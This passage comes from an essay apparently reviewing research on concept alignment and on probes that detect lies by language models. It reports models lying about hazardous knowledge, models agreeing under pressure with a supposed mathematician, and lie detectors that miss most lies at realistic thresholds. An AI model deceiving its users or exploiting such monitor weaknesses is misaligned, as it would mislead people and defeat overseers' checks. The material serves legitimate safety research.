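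Carlsmith also limits the worry by pointing out that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing people or secretly escaping human control is wrong. Borderline cases often matter less than central ones, and a system that merely avoids dishonesty will meet fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. An AI's concept of honesty could therefore differ somewhat from ours and still be safe where it matters. This seems right for most decisions, but it depends on the differences being confined to unimportant cases, and the failures of lie probes show how hard that is to know in advance.

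### Whether concepts must come before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They cite the finding that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child who both want to share juice fairly might still disagree about which division is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

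Two speakers who use the same words may not share the same concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Rane and colleagues note that people reduce this ambiguity through shared experience and conversation, and the researchers want AI systems to do the same. They add that training on human preferences changes a system's behaviour, but that this change doesn't show whether its underlying concepts have become more human.

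It is hard to dispute that a system cannot reliably follow an instruction if it has learned a different meaning for the key word. But the claim that concepts must come before values is too strong if it means that concepts must match completely. People cooperate with only rough agreement on what "democracy" means, and the concept of "harm" can't be fully separated from values, since deciding what counts as harm is partly a decision about values.

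Modern language models may already grasp human concepts well, because they have been trained on an enormous number of human judgments about lying and harm, including disputed ones. GPT-5's 85% on refusals suggests that this training helps. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that models and humans will share concepts that summarise the world efficiently, though "manipulation" may depend too much on human concerns to be one of them.

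But evidence that a model has a good concept of honesty does not show that it will be honest, because a system can grasp a concept without acting on it. The models that agreed with the supposed mathematician had answered differently without that pressure. Ying and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that separated truth from falsehood across all the kinds of statement they studied. Pushing a model's activity along this pattern made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along patterns specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The general pattern apparently reflects truth but does little to produce true answers. Similarly, the vision network's output distinguished the five-legged dogs from four-legged ones, but the full model still answered "four".

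### Which findings about images carry over

The benefit of varied examples carries over best from image classification to abstract categories. Image classifiers trained on more subtypes were more accurate on new ones. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lie together, it did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. The network already contained the necessary information, as it did when the last layer was retrained on unfamiliar breeds. But the probe and the retrained layer were both trained on the difficult kinds, so neither result predicts success on a kind they weren't trained on.

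Narrow training can also damage a broad model in both fields. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet weakened its advantage on unusual photographs. Le and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from a weaker "teacher" model. When they penalised the reward model for drifting from its original internal activity, its lead over the teacher on one unfamiliar collection grew from 1.5 to 8.2 points. The method did not help in every case, and one model still did worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar collection.

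Confidence thresholds fail here too. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that ranked most lies about hazardous knowledge above honest answers, but flagged none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. When they instead set the threshold separately for each kind of lie, so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers, all six detectors they tested this way caught fewer than half of the lies on every model. An error in setting the threshold can also inflate a published result. Cooney and colleagues found such an error in an influential 2025 study, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73%.

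Human judgment is a much less useful standard for abstract categories such as deception than for images. People who looked at the five-legged dogs for two seconds could nearly always count the legs, so a model's wrong answer was clearly an error. People cannot tell whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie by reading it, however long they take. Changing one thing at a time is also harder. An editor can add a leg to a dog and leave the rest of the picture alone. But the lies and honest denials that Al Zami and colleagues compared answer different questions, because a model cannot both know and not know the answer to the same question. A detector that separates the lies from the honest denials may therefore be responding partly to differences between the questions.
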